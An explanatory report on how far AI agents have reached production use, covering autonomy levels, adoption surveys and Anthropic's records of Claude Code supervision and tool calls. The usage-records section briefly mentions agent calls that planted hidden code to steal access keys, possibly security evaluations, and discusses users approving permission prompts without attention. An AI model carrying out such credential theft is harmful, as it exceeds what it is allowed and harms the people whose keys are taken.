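# How far AI agents have moved into production, and what the pace means for safety

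## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A chatbot without tools can only return text, and a person then decides what to do with it. Most current agents run on large language models, the same technology that powers chatbots.

Many researchers and companies now say that AI agents have moved beyond research. In *Agents in the Wild*, a tutorial by researchers from Georgetown University and four companies, Yang, Venkit and colleagues (2026) describe agents as "rapidly transitioning from research prototypes to production-scale deployments" in software engineering, scientific discovery and finance. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which draws on work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in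 Illinois, is slightly more cautious and describes agents as moving "toward production use". Industry statements go further. When the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched a body for shared agent software in December 2025, its head, Jim Zemlin, spoke of "AI infrastructure the world will rely on" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

These statements contain two claims. The first is that agents do regular work for real users, and the second is that other work would stop or suffer if the agents failed. A company can use agents every day and lose very little when they go down, so evidence that agents are used does not show that other work depends on them.

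### One task, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a worked example for its coding agent, Claude Code. The user's instruction is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts is part of a program, and the tests are short programs that check whether that part works correctly.

Software around the model combines the instruction with a list of available tools and sends both to the model as text. The model may begin with a plan. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a built-in plan-updating tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The auth.ts job is small, so the worked example goes straight to the first action.

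That action is a request to run the project's tests. A language model only produces text, so the surrounding software runs the command and adds the output, three failures, to the conversation. On the next pass, the model outputs a request to read auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it outputs a request to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, and all three pass. The model then returns a short message saying it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends.

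Correction can come from the tests or from the user. If one test had still failed, the software would have sent the error message back to the model for another attempt. In Bolin's example of a user's correction, someone asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the agent reports that it has done so, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The software adds the complaint to the earlier conversation and the loop starts again.

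The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool request, whether or not the work is right. In the auth.ts case, the tests provide an easy way to check the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that software is comparatively easy to test and review, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

### Model, harness, tool call and MCP

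The model is the language model itself. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having no memory across calls and no ability to act on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The model and harness together make up the agent. A tool call is one use of a tool, so the auth.ts task took five tool calls: two test runs, two file reads and one edit. The edit used an action tool, which is a tool that changes something outside the agent, while the file reads changed nothing.

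Two organisations can run the same model and end up with quite different agents. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's set-up on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics. The information they gave the agent about the task affected its results more than the size of the model did.

A harness also needs a way to reach outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces those connections with a common one, and Anthropic compares it to a USB-C port. The MCP documentation defines three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding agent. Each client inside the host connects to exactly one server, and each server offers particular tools or data, such as the weather server in Bolin's sample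 configuration. The host keeps the full conversation and passes a server only the context it needs. A harness's safeguards do not automatically cover tools from MCP servers. Codex, for example, confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits.

People disagree about what counts as an "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires every product it lists to have autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality, rather than choosing a single definition. In practice, a product must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. The tool-based definition used here, which is Anthropic's, is looser. A system that makes one tool call on command would meet it but not the Index's criteria. Any count of agents therefore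 depends on the definition used, and in a survey each respondent may use their own.

### Five levels of autonomy

Agents also differ in how much they do without a person directing or approving it. Engineers have long graded machines this way, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation and the later levels for self-driving cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels for agents by the role that remains for the user. They illustrate the levels with one imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and always gets the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

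| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the research | Directs the whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks which areas to explore further | Comments, pauses and requests changes, but cannot take over |
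| L4 | Approver | Chooses sources and datasets itself; stops for logins and for sign-off on the report's format | Approves or rejects at those stops |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the full report alone | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, which illustrates the paper's main argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A weak model that runs sums in the background all day, unsupervised, works at a higher level of autonomy than a strong model that must ask before each action. A benchmark score therefore cannot show how much freedom people give an agent in practice. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models could handle and the autonomy they exercise.

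The levels are less distinct than they look in the table. Feng and colleagues concede that an L4 agent may be about as risky as an L5 agent if the only difference between them is a single easy approval, and they worry about users who approve without reading. The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists a scale on which the AI is the "consultant", whereas Feng and colleagues give that name to the user. The popular phrase "human in the loop" is even vaguer. It covers anyone who approves, reviews or can stop an agent's actions during the work, so it fits an L1 operator and arguably also an L5 observer who can switch the agent off.

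### From one success to reliance

Talk of agents "arriving" tends to run together four things: a capability shown once, a pilot, production use, and reliance.

An agent that repairs the failing tests in one project has shown a capability, but little else follows from that success. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of their set-ups five times, and in 42% of them the agent finished in some runs and failed to finish in others. They allowed at most 20 minutes and used models from a single family, so the exact figure will not carry over to other agents, but single runs are probably unreliable evidence for those agents too. Benchmarks are also limited because live work seldom comes with well-specified requirements. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation built with companies that deploy agents, notes that most benchmarks draw on finished work that does, such as resolved issues on the code-hosting site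 GitHub.

A pilot is a limited trial with real users. For example, a team might let an agent repair its tests for a month, with the option to drop it at the end.

Production means regular use in real work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a prototype usually has clean inputs, working tools and a patient person ready to restart it. A production agent has to recover when a tool fails, keep a log that lets operators reconstruct a wrong action, resume long jobs after a crash, and keep working as the services it connects to change. One team may use agents in production while the next doesn't use them at all, and scaling is the spread of production use across an organisation.

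People rely on an agent once they have arranged other work around it. For example, a team that uses an agent to repair tests may no longer have anyone with time to do it by hand, or may release software faster than it could sustain without the agent. An agent can stay in production for years without people relying on it in this way.

Published figures often combine pilots with production use. *AlphaEval*, for example, quotes a single share of practitioners whose systems are "in production or pilot phases", so readers cannot tell from that figure how many agents moved from pilot to production.

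### Four tests of infrastructure

Infrastructure here means a shared system that much other work relies on, so that its failure stops or damages that work. Specialists also use "agent infrastructure" to mean systems built around agents to trace actions to whoever is responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) takes this definition from Chan and colleagues (2025). Zemlin's remark comes closer to this second sense, since his new foundation looks after MCP and similar shared components. MCP could become essential to agents even if everyone else can still do without agents.

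Four tests help to separate the cases:

1. Regular use in work that matters. People use agents routinely, in tasks where a missing or wrong result has consequences.
2. Shared standards and suppliers. Many separate users depend on the same protocols, models or vendors.
3. High cost of removal. Going back to the old way would take a lot of money, time or lost skill.
4. Failures that spread to others. When the agent breaks, people who never chose to use it feel the effect.

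These tests are a working yardstick with no official standing. They measure different properties, so a technology can pass some and fail others. Offices everywhere use spelling checkers constantly, but an outage would delay few letters. A hospital's ageing records system may follow no common standard and still be extremely expensive to replace. Agents could have similarly mixed results. Nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index run on three families of models, which counts towards the second test even if few people would miss the products. Shared suppliers also make the fourth test more important, because one fault in a common model could affect many agents at once. Until someone documents such a failure, that remains a risk and not evidence of dependence. Results may also differ by field, so agents could pass a test in software engineering that they fail in healthcare.

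### A short history

According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), the open question in AI for programming in 2021 was whether a language model could plausibly complete a single function. The loop in the auth.ts example came soon after, with ReAct, a method from Shunyu Yao and colleagues that the database company Aerospike dates to October 2022. In ReAct, a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers soon tried language models with tools outside programming too; Coscientist, a system for chemical research, appeared in *Nature* in 2023. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, then gave the field a common measure. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) credits it with showing that agents could resolve such issues.

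Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In mid-2025, Feng and colleagues cited OpenAI's Operator, Cognition's Devin and Google's Deep Research as products bringing agents into wider use. Fortune (2025) recalled in December that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said 2025 was the year agents would "join the workforce". That same month, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, whose members included rivals such as OpenAI and Google. In a statement on the foundation's site, OpenAI explained the move by saying that agents were passing "from experimentation into real-world production".

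In 2026 agents began to run longer and in groups. Anthropic wrote in February that many of the most sophisticated agents of the year before had worked in a single conversational thread, and that multi-agent systems now ran on their own for hours. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, made it possible for agents to interact with each other with minimal human oversight. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a workshop proposal to the machine-learning conference ICML, calls these groups agent-only communities, and its organisers think safety and security research still lags behind deployment. In software engineering, however, the dominant pattern was what *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* describes as "delegated execution under human supervision".

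### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers every stage and every test. Anthropic's usage records, for example, let it count what agents do through its models, but it cannot tell from an individual tool call whether the action was part of real work or an evaluation, or whether a person reviewed the result later.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
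| Surveys of businesses and workers | How many report that they use agents? | What respondents count as an agent |
| Usage records | Which actions do agents take, and how closely do people supervise them? | Other providers' customers; what happens after the action |
| Public traces in code and tool listings | What do developers build and share in the open? | Private work; whether anyone relies on it |
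| Interviews and company accounts | How do teams run agents, and where do they hold them back? | How typical those teams are |
| Controlled tests | Can agents do a given task, and do they help people do it? | Whether the result holds in daily work |
| Case reports | Did an agent contribute to a particular result? | How many attempts failed |
| Operating records | How does a system perform over months of service? | Whether other sites would see the same |
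| Incident reports | How do agents fail, and whom does the failure reach? | How often failures occur |
| Disclosure audits | What do developers publish about safety? | What they do without publishing it |

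## Surveys of businesses and workers

Most surveys of AI at work cover AI in general, so they count a chatbot that drafts emails the same as an agent that changes records. The consulting firm McKinsey asks about agents separately in its yearly survey.

### McKinsey's 2026 survey

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people in 97 nations to an online survey that ran from 4 May to 8 June. Thirty-six percent of them work for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. The questionnaire defined agents as AI systems, built on large general-purpose models, that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, so having tools would not be enough to make a system an agent. Respondents said whether their organisation was experimenting with, piloting or scaling agents in each business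 function. "Scaling" is the answer closest to regular production use.

At organisations above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

The growth at large organisations seems to come mainly from trials turning into regular use. The share still experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%, while the share with no agents barely changed, from 30% to 27%. However, only 552 people answered in both years, so the survey can't track most companies from one stage to the next. At smaller organisations, 37% were still experimenting or piloting and 41% used no agents.

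Agents are much rarer within any single function. IT comes first, with 12% of all respondents reporting that agents are scaling there, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Service operations and product development are each at 9%, marketing and sales at 8%, and human resources at 7%. Risk and legal work, corporate finance and supply chains are each at 5%, and manufacturing is last at 3%. The order of the top three means little, because even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way on each figure. The gap between IT and manufacturing is too large to be explained by that error.

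Software engineering ranks only third, despite its reputation as the field where agents have gone furthest, partly because many companies write little software of their own. McKinsey asked the question only of people whose organisation uses AI in the relevant function, but reported the answers as a share of all respondents, so a retailer with no software team lowers the figure. Among respondents at technology companies, 31% report scaling agents in software engineering. The survey is much less useful for healthcare, because its breakdown by function there is based on only 52 people from insurers and care providers.

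In answer to a separate question about coding agents, about 20% of respondents said their organisation was scaling them, rising to 31% at large organisations. A very similar-sounding question, put to the same people in the same weeks, produced a figure of 10%. Coding agents may also have spread to analysts and others outside software teams, but the difference in wording probably explains some of the gap.

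Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. This answer comes closer than any other in the survey to showing reliance on agents, because a company that builds its own tool has to maintain it and may need the agent to do so. However, respondents were not asked how important the software was, so a decision not to buy a plug-in counts as much as a decision not to buy a payroll system.

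Use has widened, but the share of respondents who credit AI with some positive effect on operating profit is 37%, about the same as in 2025. Only 6% credit it with at least 5% of operating profit and also call its value significant. These 92 respondents are more than three times as likely as the rest to report scaling agents in most functions. That doesn't show that agents caused the profits, because their companies also redesign their work and spend heavily on AI, and may differ from the others in many ways. Eighty percent of all respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but this is their impression and was not measured in a controlled test.

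One in five respondents also said operating costs, including the fees model providers charge per unit of text, had limited their organisation's use of AI. A company that can reduce its use of AI when costs rise probably doesn't depend on it, at least for the uses it cut.

### What the Census Bureau and Gallup count

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. In the latest figures, 25.0% of US establishments had done so, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Use as measured by the current question has grown steadily, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Over the same period, use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1%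 to 27.6%.

These figures cover AI of any kind. Until October, the examples on the Census form included machine learning and voice recognition as well as "virtual agents", so a business that used AI only to transcribe phone calls could answer yes.

Gallup, the polling company, surveys workers instead. Its *Artificial Intelligence* tracker shows that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. A year earlier, 45% used it at least a few times a year and 10% daily, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. Gallup doesn't separate agents from other AI in these figures either. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing than before, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort, a pattern that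 ordinary chatbots could easily produce.

Another Gallup question bears more directly on whether AI has become infrastructure. In May, only 14% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work is done there. Strong agreement is a demanding standard, and one team can depend heavily on agents while the rest of the company works as before. Still, the figure gives some reason to doubt that work in general now depends on AI.

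### Why the figures disagree

Other sources widen the range further. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with two others, including one of business executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents survey results alongside payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

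| Source | Whom the figure describes | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at smaller organisations worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| Lichtenberg, from Census data | US establishments | Any AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at organisations above $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
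| Gallup | US employees | Any AI, at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Benaich, from Ramp data | US businesses in Ramp's records | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Active use of AI | 69% |
| Allen, from the executive survey | US firms, weighted by employment | Any adoption of AI | 78% |

All of these figures could be accurate at once. They describe different groups doing different things, and the choice of group probably matters most.

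#### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

Allen thinks the biggest cause of disagreement between the surveys is the mix of firms in each one and how it counts them. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of the workers, and they use AI the most. These firms account for 2.2% of responses in the Census sample, which is close to the real population of firms, but 27.4% in the executive survey.

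Weighting can change a survey result substantially. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, based on a special round of the Census survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. When the study weighted each firm by its number of employees, the figure rose to 32%.

McKinsey's agent figures can illustrate the same effect. Suppose someone wanted a single number for all organisations and simply blended the two groups as they appear in the sample, with 36% of respondents at large organisations:

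0.36 × 40 + 0.64 × 22 = 28.5, or about 28%.

Now suppose that large organisations made up 1% of the total, which is closer to their real share of businesses:

0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 22 = 22.2, or about 22%.

As an illustration, if the aim were instead to describe where people work, and half of them worked at large organisations, the figure would be 31%. McKinsey weights its responses by each country's share of world GDP and does not correct for company size in this way.

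Even 22% is probably too high for a typical business. McKinsey's "smaller" organisations probably look little like the average firm, since they can have revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars, while about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI, compared with a quarter of US establishments in the Census data. For 22% of all US businesses to be scaling agents, almost every business that uses AI would have to be scaling them.

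Survey results also depend on respondents' jobs. A poll commissioned by the company Hubstaff found 79% of workers using AI, well above Gallup's 53%, but EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that the poll covered only full-time workers in computer-based jobs. Gallup's sample includes people who drive, cook and care for patients. In McKinsey's survey, 1,078 of the 1,490 people who answered a question about their own use of AI were senior managers or above. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. But they may also know about projects that others in the company do not, and about one in ten Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. A Berkeley survey partly avoids this lack of knowledge by asking people who build agents, but its design excludes organisations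 that have no agents.

#### What counts as use

A small change in a survey's wording can affect its results more than a year of real growth in AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025. By February 2026, about 30% answered yes to the new one. Some of them had surely started using AI in between, but companies that used AI only for accounting or advertising could also now answer yes. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, following an executive order. The form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. Until the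 effect of that change is clear, small movements in the figure will be weak evidence of changes in AI use.

"Agent" is even harder to define. McKinsey defined the term on its form, but a respondent whose company has bought a product labelled an agent may well tick the box without checking whether it plans several steps. Respondents could also fail to report agents if staff run coding agents that their managers think of as chatbots. The survey includes no way to check for either error.

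Survey results also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup found that 53% of US employees use AI at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

#### Trials, plans and regular use

Survey figures for agent adoption depend heavily on whether they count organisations that are only experimenting. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents and another 39% said it had begun experimenting. The Montana Standard added these together and reported that 62% of companies were at least testing agents, though nearly two-thirds of that group had not reached regular use. In 2026, the figure for large organisations was 40% without those experimenting and 73% with them.

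Plans are weaker evidence than trials, and they can turn out too high or too low. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Businesses in the Census survey underestimated their use of AI, which is now 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier, according to Lichtenberg.

#### Who paid

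Companies that sell AI products also publish surveys about demand for them. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) leads with the finding that 90% of respondents plan to pursue "autonomous IT". Riverbed sells software for monitoring and managing IT systems, so it has a commercial interest in that demand.

A survey's sponsor can get a useful headline without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and whom to ask. Respondents can easily say they "plan to pursue" something, since they aren't committing to a date or a budget. The same survey found that 77% require human approval, which suggests much less autonomy than the first figure does. Riverbed deserves some credit for putting both figures in the headline.

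McKinsey also has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on AI. Its finding that profits have not moved does little to promote the technology, though it might help consultants sell services to fix the problem. The Census Bureau and Gallup have less to gain from reporting high adoption, which is a reason to give the Bureau's figures and Gallup's worker polls more weight on how far AI in general has spread. Neither source can replace McKinsey's figures on agents.

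### One month's fall in unreviewed changes

Most of these surveys cover whether organisations use AI, but very few cover how much freedom they give it. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked whether organisations let agents change live systems, for example by releasing new code, with automated tests as the only check. Nobody then approves each change, so the person is an observer (L5) for that action.

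Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents let agents make some production changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% worked at organisations with no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on roughly 118 people.

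A sample that small is imprecise, but if both months had been random samples of about 118 people, a fall of more than 12 points would be unusual, and this one was 19. The main worry is that neither sample was random. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the two months drew on separate groups. People with final say over AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July. Plumb points out that the fall also appears within this group, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job titles can't explain all of it.

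In the same surveys, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt new testing software that quickly, so it seems more likely that the August group differed from the July group in ways other than seniority. If so, those differences could also explain some of the apparent loss of trust.

The 56% also combines the 32% who already allow some unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who are still building towards it. The total can therefore fall because organisations shelve their plans, even if none withdraws a permission its agents already had.

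One month's change in these samples doesn't establish a trend. It would take several more rounds, preferably with the same respondents, to show whether organisations are pulling back. The August answers are more useful as a rough picture of that group at the time, when about a third already let some changes through unreviewed and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. Failures that testing missed may explain their caution. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that reached customers.

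## Usage records from a model provider

A company that runs AI models can count what agents do instead of relying on what survey respondents report. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which examined how much freedom people give Claude models and what the models do with it.

### Single calls and whole sessions

Anthropic drew on two sets of records. The broader one is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only study each call on its own because it has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one job. If a customer's agent had repaired auth.ts, the sample might include the edit and the conversation before it, but not whether the tests then passed.

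The other set comes from Claude Code. Anthropic runs that product itself, so it can follow a session from the first instruction to the last message. These records are more complete, but they cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software development.

Privacy rules kept researchers from reading customers' transcripts, so they had Claude read them and judge, for each API call, how complex the goal was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. Anthropic checked these judgements against internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains a person's words but nobody is directing the agent, as when an agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper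 bounds.

### How long Claude Code works alone

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

The longest turns changed much more. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The rise is the study's best-known result, but it concerns a tiny share of Claude Code use.

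Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and splitting the work among subagents may shorten it further. Slow tools lengthen it. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent records, found that calls lasting over a minute made up only 4.9% of Claude's tool calls but 92% of its total tool time. An agent that waits half an hour for a test suite would therefore look as autonomous, on this measure, as one that spends half an hour making decisions.

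### How people supervise agents

Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval, meaning they approve no actions manually, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

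Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user checks each action in advance and has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting that turns this off.

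Manual approval is weak evidence of careful supervision. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warns that they stop paying close attention over time. Auto mode has since become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), so software classifiers now do much of the checking that users did by hand. Any later rise in auto-approval will partly reflect the new default, so it can't be read simply as growing trust.

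Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while people most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The records can't show whether the agent asks at the right moments, so frequent questions could mean good judgement or needless caution.

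In the API sample, human involvement falls as the work gets harder. Claude found some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. The pattern is still worrying if agents are also least reliable on complex work. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks people give it. A person may still review the finished work, but a study of single calls would miss that review.

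Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but agents make so many calls that even a small share matters for estimates of harm.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Calls that fetched and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, and calls that released bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 and 4.8. Calls that planted hidden code to steal access keys scored 6.0 and 8.0, but Anthropic suspects that many of these were security evaluations. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its sample ever went through. An unknown part of the sample is therefore probably testing, which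 makes it weaker evidence of production use than its size suggests.

### Why half the calls may not be half the work

Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the API calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The sample counts calls, and coding agents make a lot of them, so these shares may overstate software engineering's lead.

Suppose that agents complete 1,000 tasks. One hundred are coding tasks that take 50 calls each, and the other 900 take five calls each:

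- Coding: 100 × 50 = 5,000 calls.
- Everything else: 900 × 5 = 4,500 calls.
- Coding's share of calls: 5,000 ÷ 9,500 = 53%.
- Coding's share of tasks: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.

A random sample of calls would correctly show that about half are for coding, but that is five times coding's share of tasks.

The same problem affects the figures on supervision. If people in this example supervised all 900 small tasks but only half of the coding tasks, they would supervise 74% of calls and 95% of tasks. If they supervised all the coding tasks but only half of the small ones, they would supervise 76% of calls and 55% of tasks. Anthropic's figure of 73% could therefore fit very different shares of tasks being supervised.

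Tool calls also vary in duration. *TraceLab* found that 70% of Claude's tool calls lasted less than a second and together took up less than 1% of tool time. A count of calls gives a quick look at a file the same weight as a long test run.

Software still ranks first, though by a smaller margin, when usage is counted in conversations and API records. In a sample of a million of these from February 2026, coding was the most common use of Claude at 35%, according to The Decoder. Coding agents have also spread to work outside software companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis made up 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions.

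### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its records that the deployment overhang, the gap between possible and actual autonomy, is "significant". Its main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened steadily. If better models had been the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The steady rise suggests that people were gradually handing over work that existing models could already do.

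Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The research group METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that even Claude Code's longest turns are far shorter than that, but concedes that the two are not directly comparable because METR's figure measures how long a person would take.

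The smooth rise is evidence against the idea that each new model immediately lengthens the longest turns. It is much weaker evidence against slower effects of capability, because if users need weeks to discover what a new model can do, a sudden improvement would only gradually change how they use it.

The users and their tasks may also have changed, and the fall in the length of the longest turns after mid-January suggests that such changes affect turn length. Anthropic suggests that the fall may have occurred because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Neither explanation involves a less capable model. If changes in users and tasks can shorten the longest turns, they can also lengthen them.

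User growth alone probably can't explain the autumn rise, since new users tend to give the agent less freedom and should have pulled the figure down. A change in tasks is a more promising explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers October 2025 to April 2026, which includes the rise. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, including releasing and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. People were giving Claude Code different and apparently more ambitious work, which could lengthen turns without any change in how much they trusted it with a given task.

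More ambitious work could itself be a sign of an overhang, if the earlier models could have done it too. To find out, someone would have to give the older models the newer tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that it can measure only the net effect of users, tasks and product changes.

The staff figures are somewhat stronger evidence because they measure success as well as freedom. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during the same months, and a better model needs less help, so success and independence would rise together even if staff had been giving each model about as much freedom as it could handle.

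McCrory's explanation for AI's limited effect on employment suggests another reason for caution. He told Fortune (2026) in July that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged" and that complex work still depends on people to direct the systems and catch their errors. If so, agents would misuse some of the autonomy that people withhold. Withheld autonomy is an overhang in the useful sense only where agents given more freedom would still do acceptable work, which the February study did not test directly.

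### The same model in chat and in Claude Code

Comparing one model in two settings avoids part of this difficulty, because the model's capability stays the same. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, allows such a comparison. Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure of how much autonomy people give the model in the January 2026 edition. In the June edition, the latest as of mid-November, Anthropic used a five-point scale to compare Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, an agent for general office work.

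The comparison grouped sessions by what they produced, such as a document, a translation or a website. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt.

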